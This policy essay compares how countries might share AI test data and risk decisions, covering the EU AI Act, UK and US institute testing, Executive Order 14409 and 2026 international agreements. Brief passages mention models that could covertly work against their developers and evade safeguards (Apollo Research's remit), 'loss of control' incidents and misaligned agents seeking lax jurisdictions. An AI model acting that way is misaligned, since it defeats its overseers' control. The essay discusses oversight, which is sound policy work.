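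In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national AI rules. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. National regulators could still decide whether to authorise a risky model, so the agency would be more like the teams that evaluate chemical inspectors than a world regulator. The plan assumes that dangerous models will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if developers learned to train such models with far less computing.

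Anterola and colleagues suggest a minimum threshold for every company, because they worry that a company with weak rules would otherwise put pressure on its competitors to weaken theirs. They acknowledge that nobody can yet enforce such a minimum across companies. Countries could agree on a similar minimum, which would limit the harm that the most permissive among them could impose on the rest. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that harmonised rules might prevent misaligned AI agents (those that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) from finding safe havens in countries with weak regulation.

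Chemicals regulation also offers a precedent for dealing with harm that crosses borders. Gases from fridges and spray cans damaged the ozone layer above every country, whoever released them, and in 1987 governments agreed on joint limits in the Montreal Protocol. They kept making their own decisions about paint additives. A similar division might suit AI, with joint rules for harm that crosses borders and national rules for the rest.

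### What still differs between countries

Even when harm crosses borders, there are good reasons to leave many decisions to individual countries.

Countries benefit differently from the same model. The rule counts benefits only as a reason to set a higher tolerance. A country with few doctors might gain a lot from a model that helps nurses diagnose patients, and so accept more risk. Regulators disagreed about lecanemab partly because they valued the same small benefit differently, and a single AI limit for all countries would not allow for such differences. The same model can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues leave this out of their main estimate, but they show that if defensive uses of AI cancelled 75% of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the estimate would fall from about $68 billion to $31 billion. A country probably gets more of this benefit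 if its companies have people who can use such tools.

Countries' defences differ as well. If hospitals in A keep good backups and hospitals in B don't, q might be 0.01 in A and 0.05 in B. B therefore has a good reason to make its own decision about models sold there. It also has a reason to want a say in A's decisions, because an attack launched from A would do five times as much damage in B as in A.

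National rules on access can still be effective when the model runs on the developer's own servers. B can require identity checks, limit the model to vetted customers or make the developer block access from B. Some people will get around this by pretending to be in another country, but B can reduce the number of attempts made from its own territory. These rules have little effect once the weights are public.

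Political accountability is perhaps the strongest reason for each country to decide for itself. If B's government allows a model that then shuts down a hospital, voters can replace that government, but not A's regulator or an international committee. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that governments will fit AI rules to their own security, economic and ethical priorities, as they do for finance and health care, and argues that countries' rules can work together without being identical. The World Internet Conference likewise wants different systems of governance to coexist while countries make their test results easier to use across borders.

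But accountability also suffers when A allows a release that harms people in B, who have no vote in A. And where a government sets no limit, the company decides how much risk the public will bear, so keeping the decision national doesn't make it more accountable than a foreign one. For one company, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or asked regulators for guidance about its risk tolerance.

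The case for joint decisions is therefore strongest for published weights, where national rules on access have little effect and nobody can undo a mistake. It is much weaker for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because B can refuse it, set its own conditions or reverse its decision later. B would still face some harm from users abroad, but A and B could agree on a limit to that harm without agreeing on everything else.

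### The cost of interpreting the data

Sharing only test data also has a practical drawback, because each country still has to estimate N, s and q, choose a tolerance and reach a decision. Makers of biocides have complained about similar repeated work in chemicals regulation, but nobody seems to have made this objection directly to sharing AI test data.

This problem could be more serious for AI than for chemicals. With pesticides, reviewing the results costs far less than the tests, so sharing the tests saves most of the money. For some AI models, interpreting the results may cost more than the test. A set of chemistry questions can be cheap to run again, but estimating how many more attacks a model would lead to takes specialists in crime, computer security and statistics. Murray and colleagues needed four experts to help choose and refine their nine scenarios, and their nine-person panel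 assessed only one of them. For the other eight, they used AI models to imitate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The models often gave much lower estimates than the human panel for quantities such as the number of attackers.

Many governments may not have the staff to turn test data into a risk estimate. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, only 11 had reasonably stable arrangements for safety research and for modelling and measuring risk. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries, so the proportion worldwide may well be lower. A government without such staff would probably copy A's decision or ignore A's test record, even if the record were perfect.

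Differing national rules burden companies as well as governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that these differences favour large companies, which can afford to build different systems for different countries. A small developer that had to explain the same test to regulators in 30 countries might sell in only three of them.

These are good reasons to share more than data, but countries can do that without adopting each other's decisions. A could publish its calculation, with each number and the evidence for it. B would then replace only the numbers that differ in B. In the invented case, B had to change just one input, the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, before comparing the result with its own tolerance. Finding that number might take months, but B wouldn't have to build the rest of the calculation. Several small countries could also share a team of analysts and still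 make separate decisions.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It could put this into a standard form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* envisions templates with sections that developers can include or adapt for each jurisdiction. A developer might use the same section on hacking ability everywhere and write a new section on local safeguards for each country. The paper acknowledges that this will be difficult while countries demand different kinds of evidence and tests lack common standards. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a safety case can create a false sense of safety when the risks are poorly understood.

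Countries that rely on a shared analysis all repeat its mistakes. If A's analysts overlook a way to get past the safeguards, and 20 countries copy their figure for s, all 20 will underestimate the harm. Some of the work is therefore worth repeating. Two or three teams could separately estimate the most uncertain numbers and compare their answers before other countries use them, which would cost far less than 20 full assessments.

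## What AI regulators and institutes accept today

A government that wants to rely on foreign AI assessments will find test results far more easily than safety decisions. The British and American institutes publish some of what they learn about models, and the EU can act against a dangerous model, but none of them approves models before release.

| Authority | May it use foreign test data? | May it adopt a foreign risk conclusion? | Public examples |
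|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, but it has no duty to | It has no procedure for doing so | Apparently none |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Yes | The question hardly arises, because it doesn't clear models | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the US centre |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Yes | As for AISI | The same joint assessment |

### The European Union

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's documents, test a model itself, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

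Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts must be competent, objective and independent of AI developers, but the Act doesn't require them to be European, so the Commission could presumably appoint a specialist trained in London or Washington.

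Developers can probably also submit foreign test results themselves. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, along with any available reports from its outside evaluators. The code requires those evaluators to know the relevant field, have experience testing models, and keep information secure. AISI and the US centre should be able to meet these conditions, so a developer could include their reports if the institutes allowed it.

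Suppose AISI finds that a new model can take over a small company network, and the developer includes this result in its report to the AI Office. The finding would help with the report's section on cyberattacks but not the one on biological weapons. The AI Office could also insist on repeating AISI's test, which chemicals regulators can't do under Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

The Act does allow some foreign judgements about other kinds of AI. An independent body must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Article 39 lets a body in another country do this check if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body would apply the EU's requirements, so the EU would accept its conclusion without accepting its country's risk tolerance. The article doesn't cover the general-purpose models that AISI and the US centre test.

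The EU also produces few conclusions that others could adopt. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, so a model's presence on the European market shows only that the Commission has not acted against it, and the Commission may not have examined it. An order to withdraw a model would be more informative, and a stricter country could often follow it.

Europe's documentation on a model might be more useful to country B than Europe's decisions about it, but B won't receive it automatically. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only in Europe, because preparing a second, thinner set costs little compared with building the model. Others reply that signatories will follow the code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and changing a model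 for each market costs too much. Both arguments could be right, in which case B might get a model with European safeguards but no record of how well they worked. Article 78 of the Act offers a way to get that record, because it lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

### What the British and American institutes publish

Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't license models, but its published findings can help foreign regulators. In one study, it compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If B learns that a closed model is dangerous, it can expect a downloadable model with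 similar abilities fairly soon and use the time to prepare.

AISI is also careful about what it claims its results show. In December 2026 it described its findings on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had spent five months building the simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in just over five hours. Both models also did original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before, so it believed they could probably do more than the results showed.

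B can use such a floor to justify demanding safeguards, but not clearing a model. It is also a floor on ability, not harm, because AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards.

The institutes sometimes examine safeguards, which gives them part of what they need to estimate risk. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let both institutes test their models before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes are to assess the companies' safeguards as well as their models' abilities. Microsoft and the American institute also plan to develop shared datasets and working methods that would make such tests easier to repeat, which would help any country that later wanted to use the results. For now, Britain and the United States each get much of their evidence on these companies' models by testing them directly,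 so they have less need to accept each other's data.

Neither institute appears to have published a finding that a model was safe enough to release. They may give governments or developers franker advice in private, but B can't adopt a conclusion it hasn't seen.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, added another American test. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains how the scheme works. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models meet a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their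 release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

The NSA director's designation is a finding that a model is good enough at hacking to pass the threshold. It does not in itself mean that anyone considers the model too dangerous to release. A model without the designation has not been cleared either, because it might still help someone make a biological weapon, which these tests don't measure.

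Foreign regulators would struggle to use either result. They can't see the threshold, so they can't tell whether a model that narrowly missed it would worry them. Close allies might receive the details privately, but most countries probably would not.

Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently, while government agencies still make the final decisions. This would give the tests something like the outside checks that the OECD requires of chemical inspectors, except that the people checking would all be American and work under the same secrecy. B would have more reason to believe that the NSA had followed its own standard, but would still not know what the standard was.

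### When there is no government conclusion to adopt

For most models, then, neither Britain nor the United States has reached a risk conclusion that B could defer to. The developer decides whether the model is safe enough. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities, OpenAI itself decided that the restrictions were sufficient. If B automatically allowed every model already on sale in the United States, it would be deferring to OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, none of which has stated how much risk it will accept.

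Aviation regulators also leave much to companies, as the 737 MAX showed, but the American regulator certified that aircraft and had to answer for the certificate afterwards. When a foreign regulator adopts an AI developer's judgement, the developer's own government has not taken responsibility for it.

More outsiders are now examining that judgement. OpenAI agreed under a White House accord to independent assessment of its safety controls, and has since chosen four evaluators, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing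 on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

This could give B better evidence than a government institute can gather in a few days with a finished model. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and their job is to look for problems, not to decide whether a model may be released. B would have more evidence to consider, but there would be no government decision for it to rely on.

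A government can also challenge a developer's judgement afterwards. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A court might rule on whether the company acted responsibly, but probably long after customers around the world have started using the models.

### No data without access

Britain has the skills to test models, and no law stops it from using American results, but in September 2026 it risked having to wait for new American models. Kelly relayed a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American.

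The United States reportedly dropped the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Britain's access in this episode depended on the companies' cooperation and Washington's consent, while the EU can legally require a developer to let it examine a model sold in its market. A country with neither good relations nor legal powers would have to wait for others to publish their results, even if it was willing to accept them.

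### The September 2026 call for control

Several governments asked for more cooperation that same month. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

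The signatories come closest to asking for common tests. They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with qualified independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards. But they don't name any tests that every country should use, and they don't promise laws to enforce the testing they ask of companies.

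The leaders ask for much less sharing of results, and they don't ask anyone to accept a foreign test. Governments would share reports of serious safety incidents. The leaders also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". This might mean letting a country without an institute use another country's results, or helping it build an institute.

The signatories propose that UN members explore a new international institution, which could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold. The governments would first have to agree that the model had crossed it, so they would need a shared capability finding or an evaluator whose finding they all accepted. This proposal is the closest the signatories come to asking for common decisions on releasing models, but each government could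 still make its own decision.

### Agreements since then

Governments reached several other agreements between late September and late November 2026. Under most of these, governments would exchange methods or findings, but none requires a country to accept another's clearance of a model.

| Agreement | What the parties plan to share | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | Views on risks, warnings of serious incidents and, since November, testing practices | Methods and warnings, with no test results |
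| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | Information on risks and abilities, and possibly coordinated evaluations | Capability findings |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Capability findings, and perhaps test data and risk estimates |
| UK–Norway statement, 12 November | Testing practices and knowledge of abilities and risks | Capability findings |

The Paris Call would do the most to make foreign results usable. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' participation matters because companies hold much of the evidence. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive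 findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could include testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results, so B could look up a result without first negotiating with A.

The limit to non-sensitive findings would probably exclude the full transcripts that B most needs to check a dangerous-capability test. Unlike MAD, the Paris Call places its commitment on those who run a test rather than those who receive the results. The testers promise to publish their findings, and readers are free to ignore them. National authorities keep their oversight of companies and can either write the safety standards that companies follow or recognise existing ones, so a country could apply a foreign standard and still make its own decisions.

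When BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Some observers expect voluntary promises like these to develop gradually into shared assessments and common standards, a view that Schwab and colleagues discuss. With chemicals, the legal duty came first, which gave governments a strong reason to make the inspections work.

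Britain and Canada come closer to using the language of recognition. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out their plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". For example, Canada might accept that a developer had properly protected its model from theft because the developer met a British standard. That would resemble accepting a laboratory's Good Laboratory Practice status.

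They also plan to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This could let those five countries share transcripts that are too dangerous to publish. Norway isn't a member, but its agreement with Britain, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, provides for the two countries' institutes to share testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. Under its terms, the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

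The United States and China are at an earlier stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold regular talks. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

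In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text, includes his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Sharing methods would help each side interpret the other's tests, but neither has promised to send any results. The incident warnings may be more useful at first, because a country's bad news about its own models is credible even to a rival.

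The two countries have also reached one conclusion together. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They could agree without exchanging test data because the rule doesn't depend on what a particular model can do, whereas a decision to let a Chinese model onto the American market would. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and described America's technological lead as the best defence against them.
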